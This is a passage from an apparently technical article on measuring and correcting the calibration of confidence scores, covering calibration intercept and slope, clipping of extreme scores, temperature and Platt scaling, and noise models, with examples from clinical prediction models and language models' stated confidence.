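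| Test | Versions compared | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | 5% threshold | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ | as they stand, shifted and stretched | 18.5 | 2 | 5.99 | 0.0001 |
| Intercept: $a = 0$, given $b = 1$ | as they stand, shifted | 6.5 | 1 | 3.84 | 0.011 |
| Slope: $b = 1$, with $a$ free | shifted, shifted and stretched | 12.0 | 1 | 3.84 | 0.0005 |

The intercept and slope test statistics add up to the overall test statistic, so they divide the total miscalibration into a part due to the average and a part due to the spread. Here about two thirds comes from the spread. Van Calster and colleagues call scores "weakly calibrated" when they have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the condition the overall test checks.

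Harrell and Lee had already proposed likelihood-ratio tests of these three hypotheses. They use two models that predict whether patients with a type of lymphoma will respond completely to treatment to show why the division is useful. They developed both models on 110 patients and tested them on another 116. One model failed both the intercept and slope tests. The other needed a correction to its average prediction but not to its slope, and its predictions were far better overall.

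Cox's original tests used a shortcut that avoids fitting a model. For the intercept, the test statistic is the square of the number right minus the sum of the scores, divided by the sum of $p(1-p)$. In the example this is $(-15)^2/33 = 6.8$, close to the 6.5 from the likelihood ratio. For the overall test, the shortcut gives 25.0, well above the likelihood ratio's 18.5. Harrell and Lee warn that the approximation can be poor when the scores are far from calibrated.

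If the miscalibration is mostly a shift and a stretch, testing two parameters will also detect it with fewer answers than testing bins. A standard goodness-of-fit test on ten bins has nine degrees of freedom if the analyst tests the scores on new data, so its statistic must exceed 16.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The statistic for the two-parameter test must exceed only 6.0, but that test can miss errors of any other shape.

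Ordinary regression software tests whether a coefficient is 0, but the calibration slope should be tested against 1. In the example, the likelihood-ratio test of $b = 0$ has a p-value of 0.02. This is evidence that the scores carry some information about which answers are right, but it doesn't show whether they are spread correctly. The pmcalibration code therefore recomputes the test against 1.

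The comparison with $b = 0$ is still useful, because it shows whether the scores do better than a constant. A constant score of 67.5%, the model's overall accuracy, would have a log-likelihood of −126.1, which is better than the −132.8 of the actual scores. The scores do separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree, but they exaggerate the difference so much that a constant does better by this measure. Harrell and Lee base an index of overall quality on the same comparison, and it is negative for these scores.

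### Other numbers called a slope

Two other quantities share the name, and both use raw percentages. The linear slope comes from an ordinary straight-line regression of correctness on confidence:

$$\text{linear slope} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(p, y)}{\operatorname{var}(p)}.$$

The linear slope, like the calibration slope, is 1 for perfectly calibrated scores. In the example, accuracy rises by 15 points while confidence rises by 30, so the linear slope is 0.5. The slope on the log-odds scale is 0.39.

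The linear slope and the calibration slope can fall on opposite sides of 1. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 90%, and 95% of the time at a confidence of 99%. Accuracy rises by 15 points for a 9-point rise in confidence, so the linear slope is 1.67 and the scores look too bunched. The calibration slope is 0.65, which means that they are too spread out. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 10 percentage points at the lower score to 4 at the higher one, but the model makes twice as many errors as its scores imply at 90% and five times as many at 99%. For models whose scores are mostly above 90%, a paper that reports "the slope" without naming the scale omits essential information.

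The discrimination slope reverses the regression and predicts confidence from correctness. Pencina, Fine and D'Agostino (2016), in *Discrimination slope and integrated discrimination improvement*, define it this way for medical predictions, with the occurrence of the event in place of correctness. Because the label has only two values, the result is a difference between two averages:

$$\text{discrimination slope} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(p, y)}{\operatorname{var}(y)} = \bar p_{\text{right}} - \bar p_{\text{wrong}}.$$

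In the example, mean confidence is 76.7% on right answers and 71.5% on wrong ones, so the discrimination slope is about 0.05. The discrimination slope has no ideal value for calibrated scores. If the model had been right on exactly 60% of the answers it gave 60% confidence and 90% of those it gave 90%, its linear and calibration slopes would both be 1, but its discrimination slope would be only 0.12. The discrimination slope reaches 1 only when every right answer has a score of 100% and every wrong one 0%.

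Despite its name, the discrimination slope also depends on calibration. Replacing the scores of 60% and 90% with the observed accuracies of 60% and 75% cuts the slope in half, to about 0.026, even though the order of the answers stays the same. The original scores inflated the slope by exaggerating the difference between good and bad answers. Pencina and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful as long as analysts account for this dependence.

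*Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on estimating the uncertainty of language models, includes a baseline that fits a logistic regression of correctness on the stated confidence itself, not on its log-odds. This is a reasonable way to recalibrate scores, but the coefficient is not a calibration slope. On the 200 answers in the example, it would be 2.31 without a penalty. For perfectly calibrated scores, it would be 5.97 if the scores were 60% and 90% and 4.05 if they were 40% and 60%, so no single value indicates good calibration.

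The software settings also affect the coefficient. The *Pinocchio* regression uses scikit-learn, a Python library, with its default penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. On these 200 answers, that penalty would reduce the coefficient from 2.31 to 1.13. An analyst who wants a calibration slope has to use log-odds and switch the penalty off.

### Scores of exactly 0% and 100%

The regression cannot use unadjusted scores of 0% and 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. When Austin and Steyerberg compared methods for predicting death after a heart attack, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, gave some patients a predicted risk of exactly zero. The researchers therefore used probabilities instead of log-odds for one of their calibration curves.

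Other analysts either drop scores of exactly 0 and 1 or clip them, which means moving them slightly inwards. The pmcalibration function drops them and warns that excluding or replacing them "will affect results". *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* clips at $10^{-6}$ from 0 and 1 and records how many predictions were that close. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), a study of data from a cryptocurrency platform, clips at $10^{-8}$. Guthrie and Franck's BRcal package clips at about $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ by default.

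These look like technical details, and in percentage terms they are invisible. On the log-odds scale they are enormous. Suppose that the model in the example also gave 50 answers a confidence of 100%, and that 45 of them were right. Fitting the regression to all 250 answers gives the following slopes:

| Treatment of the scores of 100% | Log-odds used | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | none | 0.39 |
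| Changed to 99% | 4.6 | 0.42 |
| Changed to 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.29 |
| Clipped at $10^{-6}$ | 13.8 | 0.13 |
| Clipped at $10^{-8}$ | 18.4 | 0.09 |
| Clipped at $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 36.0 | 0.04 |

The slope depends more on the clipping level than on the model's behavior. The 50 answers have an accuracy of 90%, or log-odds of 2.2, and the fitted line has to come close to that value wherever clipping places them, so the line gets flatter as clipping moves them further to the right. Even if all 50 had been right, the slope would be 0.65 with the scores changed to 99% and 0.43 with clipping at $10^{-6}$.

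Clipping affects the tests too. If even one answer with a confidence of 100% is wrong, the unclipped scores assign probability zero to the observed data, so the log-likelihood without recalibration is minus infinity. Each such error lowers that log-likelihood by 13.8 with clipping at $10^{-6}$, and by 18.4 with clipping at $10^{-8}$. At either threshold, five such errors are enough to make the overall statistic exceed 100.

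Dropping the 100% scores avoids choosing an arbitrary replacement, but it removes the model's most certain answers, which users would often accept without checking. It also makes two models hard to compare if one gives 100% scores more often. The linear slope is much less sensitive to replacing these scores. For these 250 answers, it is 0.64 with the scores left at 100% and 0.65 with them changed to 99%.

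No rule for handling scores of 0% and 100% is correct in general, because it is unclear how small a chance of error a language model's stated 100% represents. A reader can judge a published slope only if the paper gives the number of such scores and the rule it used for them. Calculating the slope at two clipping levels, such as 99% and 99.9%, shows whether the result depends on the rule. The accuracy of the answers at exactly 100% is worth reporting separately, since calculating it doesn't require a logarithm.

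## How the two measures disagree and how to read them together

The average gap and the calibration slope respond to different errors, so a good value of one is no evidence of a good value of the other. Stevens and Poppe demonstrated this with a formula that predicts how far a patient's blood pressure at home will differ from the reading in the clinic. They added 30 mmHg to every prediction. The predictions became too high for every patient in the test data, by between 4 and 60 mmHg, but the slope stayed at 1.015. (The outcome is a measurement, so this slope comes from a straight-line regression.)

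Stevens and Poppe also found the two measures to be nearly independent in figures from a study of deep vein thrombosis. The study's researchers developed a model on 11 datasets, tested it on a twelfth, and repeated this until each dataset had served once as the test. Across the 12 tests, the correlation between the slope and the ratio of expected to observed events was only 0.016, although the exact figure means little because the tests were few and the models shared most of their development data. Many researchers still report the slope alone. It was the only measure of calibration in 17 of the 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that Stevens and Poppe reviewed.

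### Two profiles with the same scores

Suppose that a model answers 300 questions and gives 100 answers a confidence of 55%, 100 a confidence of 75% and 100 a confidence of 95%. Its mean confidence is 75%. The table shows two possible outcomes, profile A and profile B:

| Confidence | Answers | Right in profile A | Right in profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 31 | 65 |
| 75% | 100 | 52 | 75 |
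| 95% | 100 | 87 | 85 |
| All | 300 | 170 | 225 |

The measures from the previous sections give these values:

| Measure | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | +18.3 points | 0 |
| Calibration intercept | −1.02 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Joint intercept | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| ECE | 0.183 | 0.067 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Profile A comes from subtracting 1 from the log-odds of every score and rounding to whole answers. The rounding makes its slope 0.98 instead of exactly 1. Profile A fails on calibration-in-the-large but passes on slope, and Profile B does the reverse.

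On a reliability diagram, all three points of profile A lie below the diagonal, by 24, 23 and 8 percentage points. From the lowest point to the highest, accuracy rises by 56 percentage points while confidence rises by 40, so the points climb more steeply than the diagonal even though the calibration slope is 1. This is because the slope is measured on the log-odds scale, where the same shift changes a probability near 50% much more than one near 100%.

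Profile B's points lie on a straight line half as steep as the diagonal. The line starts 10 points above the diagonal at a confidence of 55%, meets it at 75% and ends 10 points below it at 95%. The errors at the two ends cancel in the average.

### Who each profile misleads

Profile A misleads a user who accepts all the answers and uses the scores to estimate how many are wrong. The scores imply 75 wrong answers, but there are 130. With profile B, the scores also imply 75 wrong answers, which is the correct number.

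A user who acts only on answers marked 95% expects 5 errors in 100, but gets 13 with profile A and 15 with profile B. So profile B, which has no average gap, is slightly worse for this user than profile A, which has a gap of 18 points. Profile B is also underconfident at the low end, so a user who discards every answer marked 55% as little better than a coin toss loses answers that are right 65% of the time.

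Net benefit, a measure from medical decision research, puts a number on such losses. It assumes that a user acts on an answer only if its probability of being right is at least some threshold $t$. A user who is indifferent at exactly that threshold must regard one wrong action as costing as much as $t/(1-t)$ right actions gain. The net benefit per answer is therefore

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{right actions}}{N} - \frac{\text{wrong actions}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

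Acting on none of the answers has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means the user would do better to ignore them all.

At a threshold of 70%, one wrong action cancels 2.33 right ones, and the user acts on the answers marked 75% and 95%. In profile A, 139 of these are right and 61 are wrong, which gives a net benefit of −0.01. If the scores were corrected to 31%, 52% and 87%, the user would act only on the top group, and the net benefit would be +0.19. Profile B's net benefit at this threshold is +0.22, so it does no harm.

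At a threshold of 90%, one wrong action cancels the benefit of nine right ones. Under both profiles, the user acts on the answers marked 95%, but their true accuracy is below 90%, so acting on them does more harm than good. The net benefit is −0.10 for profile A and −0.17 for profile B.

In the paper that defines the calibration hierarchy, Van Calster and colleagues prove that this kind of harm can't occur if the observed frequency matches the prediction at every level of prediction, because the net benefit is then never below that of acting on everything or on nothing. They also simulated a model whose predictions were too extreme, and at some thresholds its net benefit was below that of one of these default strategies. Recalibrating the predictions with a flexible curve removed the problem.

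### The joint intercept is not calibration-in-the-large

Profile B has no average gap, so its calibration intercept is exactly 0. Its joint intercept, which measures something different, is +0.58.

The joint intercept is the value of the fitted line $a + bx$ at $x = 0$, the log-odds of a 50% confidence. A joint intercept of +0.58 means the line predicts 64% accuracy for an answer marked 50%. No answer in profile B has that score, and the intercept doesn't directly measure the average of the scores the model did give.

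The two intercepts can have opposite signs. In the two-level example of the previous section, the joint intercept was +0.25 and the calibration intercept was −0.42. A reader who mistook the joint intercept for the calibration intercept would conclude that an overconfident model was underconfident.

If the slope is 1, both regressions fit the same line and the intercepts are equal. The intercepts move apart as the slope departs from 1, and faster if most scores are far from 50%. This is easy to see in medical predictions of rare events. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) treat the slope, the joint intercept and calibration-in-the-large as three separate measures in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*. They fitted a model with 17 predictors to 2,188 heart attack patients, of whom 135 (6.2%) died within 30 days, and estimated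 how it would perform on new patients from the same population.

| Measure | Ideal value | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.755 to 1.053 |
| Joint intercept | 0 | −0.593 to 0.215 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.205 to 0.202 |

The interval for calibration-in-the-large is centred on zero, while the interval for the joint intercept is centred near −0.19 and is twice as wide. The joint intercept is the fitted line's value at a predicted risk of 50%. With a death rate of 6%, most predicted risks must be far below that, so the line is extrapolated to a region with few patients. A slope slightly below 1 then produces a negative intercept, and uncertainty about the slope makes the intercept more uncertain.

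Some published work still confuses the two intercepts. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the intercept of the joint regression as the measure of calibration-in-the-large. It also reverses the sign, associating an intercept above 0 with overconfidence, although in its own equation a positive intercept raises the expected accuracy above the score.

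Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, also estimate the intercept and slope together and interpret a negative intercept as overall overprediction. One of their models predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant, using 569 records from Wisconsin. Before recalibration, it had a joint intercept of −0.205 and a slope of 0.162. By their rule, the model overpredicts risk, but the mean prediction and the event rate were both 37.3%. After recalibration, the intercept of −0.093 still suggested overprediction, although the mean prediction of 37.1% was, if anything, slightly too low.

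Garcia and colleagues report the mean prediction and the event rate next to the intercept, so readers can notice the contradiction. Readers can't do this when a paper gives only an intercept and a slope. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* follows the safest practice. It takes the slope from the joint fit and the intercept from a fit with the slope fixed at 1, and it also reports the difference between the mean prediction and the event rate. If a paper doesn't state how it estimated the intercept, that difference is a better guide to whether confidence is too high.

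### One line, different gaps

The joint fit makes the adjusted scores $q_i$ add up to the number of right answers. The average gap is therefore also the average distance between the original scores and the adjusted ones:

$$\text{average gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - q_i).$$

When the slope is below 1, scores above the point where the calibration curve crosses the diagonal are too high, and scores below it are too low. The sign of the average gap therefore depends on how many scores lie on each side of that point and how far they are from it.

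The line for profile B crosses the diagonal at a confidence of 73%. Suppose that the relation between score and accuracy stays the same, but the model answers other sets of questions, on which it gives other scores:

| Scores, in equal numbers | Mean confidence | Expected accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 60%, 65% | 60% | 68% | −8 points |
| 55%, 75%, 95% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 85%, 90%, 95% | 90% | 82% | +8 points |

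The slope is 0.40 and the joint intercept is +0.58 in every row. If three researchers each tested the model on a different one of these sets and reported only the average gap, one would call it underconfident, one well calibrated and one overconfident.

With a slope above 1, the pattern reverses, as in the lifespan test of Michael and colleagues. On the log-odds scale, a line through the average confidence and true chance of success at the test's narrowest and widest margins has a slope of about 2.3 and crosses the diagonal at about 65%. These values are rough because the line is drawn through averages, not fitted to individual answers by regression. Still, it shows how a single line can describe a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

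The line relating confidence to accuracy can also differ between question sets. Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on law-school logic questions, where the models averaged 58.6% accuracy. They found underconfidence on science questions and reading comprehension for every model except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V3, with gaps of +10 points on trivia and −10 on science questions, was more confident but less accurate on trivia than on science. A single rising line could hardly produce both results, so the relation between score and accuracy must have differed between the two sets.

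If the same regression line fits both question sets, one correction will work for both, even though their average gaps have opposite signs. If the lines differ, a correction fitted to one set can worsen calibration on the other. The average gaps alone can't distinguish these cases, so an analyst has to fit the regression separately for each set and compare the slopes and joint intercepts.

### Shift, scale, or both

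Three standard corrections work on the log-odds of confidence, $x$:

- A shift replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the calibration intercept.
- Temperature scaling replaces $x$ with $x/T$. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them away from it.
- Platt scaling replaces $x$ with $a + bx$, using the joint intercept and the calibration slope. John Platt proposed it for turning the raw output of a classifier into probabilities.

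Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$. Guo and colleagues proposed it for neural networks, where it divides the raw outputs of the last layer by $T$, but it can be applied to stated confidence in the same way.

The following table applies the corrections to the two profiles. The temperatures are those that fit the 300 answers best by maximum likelihood.

| | Score of 55% | Score of 75% | Score of 95% | Average gap |
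|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profile A: accuracy** | 31% | 52% | 87% | |
| Shift of −1.02 | 31% | 52% | 87% | 0 |
| Temperature of 2.0 | 53% | 63% | 81% | +9 points |
| **Profile B: accuracy** | 65% | 75% | 85% | |
| Temperature of 1.45 | 53% | 68% | 88% | −5 points |
| Platt scaling, $a$ = 0.58, $b$ = 0.40 | 66% | 74% | 85% | 0 |

A shift corrects profile A completely. Temperature scaling only halves the average gap, because it adjusts the spread of the scores when the error is in their level.

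Temperature scaling doesn't fix profile B, even though the profile's only fault is the spread of its scores. It shrinks scores towards 50%, but the line for profile B crosses the diagonal at 73%. Every score in the profile is above 50%, so temperature scaling lowers all of them, including the 55% scores that were already too low. The average gap goes from 0 to −5 points, and ECE rises slightly, from 0.067 to 0.073. Platt scaling works because its joint intercept lets the scores shrink towards 73% instead.

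Temperature scaling is the right correction only if the joint intercept is close to 0, whatever the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Otherwise the correction must include the intercept too, even though the intercept is a poor summary of average confidence.

The next table shows the combinations of average gap and slope. "Most" refers to the size of the error in log-odds, and the last row gives the correction for each column.

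| Average gap | Slope below 1 | Slope of 1 | Slope above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Overconfident on average, most at the high scores | Overconfident by the same factor in odds at every score (profile A) | Overconfident on average, most at the low scores |
| Zero | High scores too high, low scores too low (profile B) | Passes both checks | High scores too low, low scores too high |
| Negative | Underconfident on average, most at the low scores | Underconfident by the same factor in odds at every score | Underconfident on average, most at the high scores |
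| **Correction** | Temperature above 1 if the joint intercept is 0, otherwise Platt scaling | Shift, if the gap is not zero | Temperature below 1 if the joint intercept is 0, otherwise Platt scaling |

A joint intercept near 0 is most likely when the scores are probabilities for one of two symmetrical categories. In Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, each score is the probability that a picture shows a vehicle rather than an animal. For 10,000 test pictures, the best correction raised the odds to the power 0.17 and multiplied them by 0.89. This correction leaves a score of 46% unchanged, which is close to 50%, so the multiplication has little effect. A score of 99% becomes 66% with it and 69% without it.

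Confidence in a chosen answer is different, because a model's stated confidence is usually above 50% even when most of its answers are wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared the corrections on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions from each set and tested it on the rest.

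Gemma3-1B, the smallest Google model in the study, got 25.5% of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262 and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Shen proves that temperature scaling had to fail, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive number gives positive log-odds, so a score above 50% stays above 50% at any temperature. If all the scores start above 50% and the accuracy is 25.5%, the average gap can't fall below 24.5 points, and neither can ECE. At best, the method can raise the temperature until every score is almost 50%. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the search for a temperature reached its upper limit of 100.

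Temperature scaling left a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations, though usually by a small margin. Shen chose the temperature to minimise ECE directly, which favours temperature scaling in this comparison. For Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, both corrections raised ECE from 0.023 to 0.033. With 200 questions to fit on, correcting scores that are already close to right can add more error than it removes.

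### The ranking of answers stays the same

None of these corrections helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. If one answer has a higher score than another, so that $x_i > x_j$, and $b$ is positive, then $a + bx_i > a + bx_j$. Converting back to a probability preserves this order because the sigmoid function is increasing. AUROC depends only on the order, so it remains 0.75 for profile A and 0.62 for profile B.

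The proof covers shifts, where $b = 1$, and temperature scaling, where $b = 1/T$. It also covers Platt scaling if the slope is positive, as Shen found in all 22 combinations. A negative slope would reverse the order, and a slope of 0 would give every answer the same score.

The correction keeps the answers in the same order, so a user who accepts only the top tenth will accept the same answers and make the same number of errors. It helps users who choose a threshold for the accuracy it represents. In profile B, a user who wants at least 90% accuracy would accept the answers marked 95% before the correction and none afterwards, since their corrected score is 85%.

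Scores can therefore be well calibrated after correction and still be nearly useless for choosing between answers. Gemma3-1B had an AUROC of 0.516 on the science questions, so its corrected scores come close to the constant-confidence case described earlier. Gemma3-12B was right 89.2% of the time on the same questions, but its AUROC was only 0.509.

Isotonic regression, another common correction, can lose part of the ranking. It fits a non-decreasing step function, which can give the same corrected score to answers whose original scores differed. In Shen's tests it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one. A user then has fewer thresholds to choose from.

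The guarantee also applies only to answers that go through the same correction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. These corrections leave a score of 95% at 95% on the science questions but lower it to 58% on TruthfulQA. A science answer marked 90% therefore moves from below a TruthfulQA answer marked 95% to far above it. Separate corrections can improve the ranking of a mixed set of questions, as long as the user knows which dataset each question comes from.

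### A model that fails both checks

The model for blocked coronary arteries mentioned earlier, which Van Calster and colleagues present as a case study, belongs in the top left cell of the table of combinations. Its developers used data on 5,677 patients with chest pain from 18 European and American centres. In the later test on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the calibration intercept was −1.04, the slope was 0.63 and the AUROC was 0.69.

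The intercept of −1.04 means that the predicted odds of disease were on average almost three times too high. In Innsbruck, 44% of the patients had the disease. If every patient had received the same prediction, this intercept would imply a prediction of 69%. Since the predictions varied, their mean must have been between 44% and 69%. The slope means that the predictions were also too far apart, so a high prediction was likely to be too high for both reasons. For patients with low predictions, the two errors went in opposite directions.

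Van Calster and colleagues suggest that updating a model of this type may start with its intercept. In this case, an intercept shift of −1.04 would have corrected the average prediction, but the slope would have stayed at 0.63, leaving the model with the same fault as profile B. Platt scaling would have corrected both the average and the spread, but it requires the joint intercept, which a reader cannot calculate from the two published numbers without the individual predictions.

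The researchers instead refitted the model, estimating new coefficients for the predictors, which improved the calibration. Refitting can also change how patients rank, so unlike the corrections above, it can raise the AUROC. It needs a large sample because it estimates many more numbers than a shift or slope correction does. Measuring how much the model has improved requires further patients, because a logistic regression refitted without a penalty always has a slope of 1 on the patients used to refit it, as Takano and colleagues show.

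## What pushes the slope above or below one

The slope of 0.63 in Innsbruck shows that the coronary artery model's predictions were too far apart for those patients, but not why. Scores can be too far apart because a system exaggerates real differences between cases, or because random error scatters them. Scores can also be too close together, and random error can hide this completely. A simple model of how scores arise separates these causes.

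### Signal and noise

Suppose that each question has a true chance of a right answer, such as the share of many attempts that a language model would get right. Write $\theta$ for the log-odds of that chance. Across questions, $\theta$ has mean $m$ and variance $T$. The stated log-odds $x$ follow $\theta$ imperfectly:

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + e.$$

The score moves by $k$ when the truth $\theta$ moves by one unit. The random error $e$ has mean zero and variance $S$ and is unrelated to $\theta$. Adding a constant to every score would change the average gap but would not affect what follows.

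The best straight-line prediction of the true log-odds from the stated ones has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the stated ones. The error is unrelated to $\theta$, so the covariance is $kT$. The variance of $x$ is $k^2T + S$. Therefore

$$b \approx \frac{kT}{k^2T + S}.$$

The sign is approximate because the calibration slope comes from right-or-wrong labels. When the scores contain noise, answers with the same score have different true chances of being correct, and averaging those chances pulls accuracy towards 50%. In the examples below, this lowers the slope by up to about a tenth.

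The table uses $T = 1$ and a typical question with a 75% chance of a correct answer. The last two columns give the median score on a hard question, where the true chance is 52%, and on an easy one, where it is 89%.

| Cause | $k$ | $S$ | Slope | Score on hard question | Score on easy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 29% | 96% |
| Noise alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 52% | 89% |
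| Compression with noise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 65% | 83% |
| Compression alone | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 65% | 83% |

Exaggeration is the simplest cause of a low slope. The system distinguishes hard questions from easy ones, but its confidence varies twice as much as it should between them, so answers marked 96% are right 89% of the time.

Noise gives the same slope without any exaggeration. The median score on every question is correct, yet answers marked 96% are right only about 87% of the time. Some of these answers are to very easy questions, but more are to ordinary questions whose scores happened to be too high, because ordinary questions are more common.

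Platt scaling fully corrects exaggerated scores and recovers the true probabilities. When the scores are noisy, it only makes them correct on average, because rescaling can't identify which of the answers marked 96% got that score because of noise. Noise therefore needs a different remedy.

Averaging several independent scores for the same answer reduces noise. With four scores, $S$ falls from 1 to 0.25 and the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Ariely and colleagues, who studied averaging human probability estimates, note that single estimates are generally too extreme, with clear exceptions. Averaging can't remove an error that recurs in every score, such as a fixed misjudgement of a particular question.

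### When compression and noise cancel

In the table's third row, the slope is 1 even though confidence moves only half as far as the truth. Compression alone would give a slope of 2, but the noise lowers it to 1. The system is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but the slope doesn't show this.

These scores are reasonably well calibrated in the usual sense, since about 81% of the answers marked 83% are right. A sensible forecaster who could see only part of what makes a question hard would give the same scores, staying close to the average. A slope of 1 means that the scores vary as much as the information behind them justifies, which can be much less than the true chances of being right vary.

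Averaging worsens calibration when noise and compression in the scores offset each other to give a slope of 1. Averaging four independent scores per answer would cut the noise variance to about 0.06 but leave the compression in place, so the slope would rise from 1 to 1.6.

The formula also gives the condition for a slope above 1, which is

$$S < k(1-k)\,T.$$

The right-hand side is positive only if $k$ is between 0 and 1, so in this model a slope above 1 can only come from compression. A slope below 1 is harder to interpret because exaggeration, noise, or compression with enough noise can all produce it.

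### Noise from counting samples

Weather forecasters run a forecasting model many times and use the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. With few runs, this share is noisy. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) shows that this noise flattens the line on a reliability diagram even when the forecasting system is perfectly reliable, and derives estimators that correct the slope for the number of runs. The amount of flattening also differs between forecast categories that each have a long-term probability of one third, because the underlying probabilities vary more in some categories than in others.

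Scoring a language model's answer by its share of ten samples, as Tian and colleagues did, also adds sampling noise that lowers the slope. Suppose the share over unlimited samples would be perfectly calibrated, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Using ten samples adds a variance of 0.017 to the true variance of 0.04, so the linear slope is 0.04/0.057, or 0.70. With 100 samples it is 0.96. An analyst who saw only the ten-sample result might conclude that the model was overconfident, even though the low slope came mostly from using too few samples.

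### The same system on other questions

The slope also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty ($T$ in the formula). The next table uses the same system, with $k = 0.5$ and $S = 0.25$, and changes only the questions. Average accuracy and average confidence are both 50% on each set.

| Variation in difficulty ($T$) | Slope | AUROC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0 |
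| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 0 |

If a system's scores are noisy and too close together, its slope can be above or below one depending on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The slope rises above one on questions that range from trivial to nearly impossible, because most of the variation in the scores is signal and the compression is visible. When the questions are similarly difficult, most of the variation is noise, which lowers the slope. A benchmark of similarly difficult questions can therefore make a system's scores look too extreme even though the system compresses them.

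### Two ways to group the same answers

The calibration slope comes from grouping answers by score and measuring how often each group is right. An analyst who knows the true chances can also group questions by true chance and measure each group's average score. In the model, the slope of this second line is $k$.

The two lines can lead to opposite conclusions. Take $k = 0.8$, $T = 1$ and $S = 1$, with an average chance of 50%. Questions with a true chance of 88% get a median score of 83%, so the scores look too cautious. But only about 70% of answers marked 88% are right, so the scores look too extreme.

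| Cause | Accuracy by score | Score by true chance ($k$) | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 0.5 | 2 | too extreme both ways |
| Noise alone | 0.5 | 1 | too extreme, correct |
| Compression with noise | 1 | 0.5 | correct, too cautious |
| Mild compression, heavy noise | 0.49 | 0.8 | too extreme, too cautious |

The product of the two slopes is $k^2T/(k^2T+S)$, the squared correlation between stated and true log-odds. Any noise makes this product less than 1, so at least one slope must be below 1 and a noisy system cannot pass both tests.

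Psychologists studying how people revise their opinions examined stated probabilities as a function of the correct ones, and generally found people too conservative. Those studying calibration plotted the share of correct answers against stated confidence, and generally found people overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both effects with a model that treats a person's stated probability as a true judgement plus random error.

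The calibration slope suits someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because that person sees the score and not the true chance. Grouping answers by true chance instead suits a developer who wants to know whether confidence responds to difficulty, but it requires knowing the true chances, which few benchmarks provide. The lifespan test of Michael and colleagues is an exception, because life tables supply them. The slope of about 2.3 in the previous section came from averages over many answers in that test. Averaging removes most of the noise, so that slope is close to $1/k$, and the calibration slope for individual answers could be much lower.

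### Hard and easy questions

In a typical experiment on human confidence, people choose between two answers to a question such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, then state a confidence between 50% and 100%. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% of the answers right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and language models show it too.

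One explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an imperfect signal to vary less than the thing it tracks. A change in difficulty directly affects accuracy, but it affects confidence only as far as a person notices it, which corresponds to $k$ below 1. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation.

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) provides better evidence that the effect can arise without any bias in thinking. It identifies several ways the method of measurement alone can create the effect.

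The response scale runs from 50% to 100%, so a person who is certain can err only downwards and a person who is guessing can err only upwards. Random reporting errors therefore push stated confidence towards the middle of the scale, 75%. In the extreme case, people would spread their answers evenly over the scale whatever the question, and their average confidence would be 75% on every set of questions. They would be overconfident whenever accuracy was below 75% and underconfident whenever it was above, which matches the crossover that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found.

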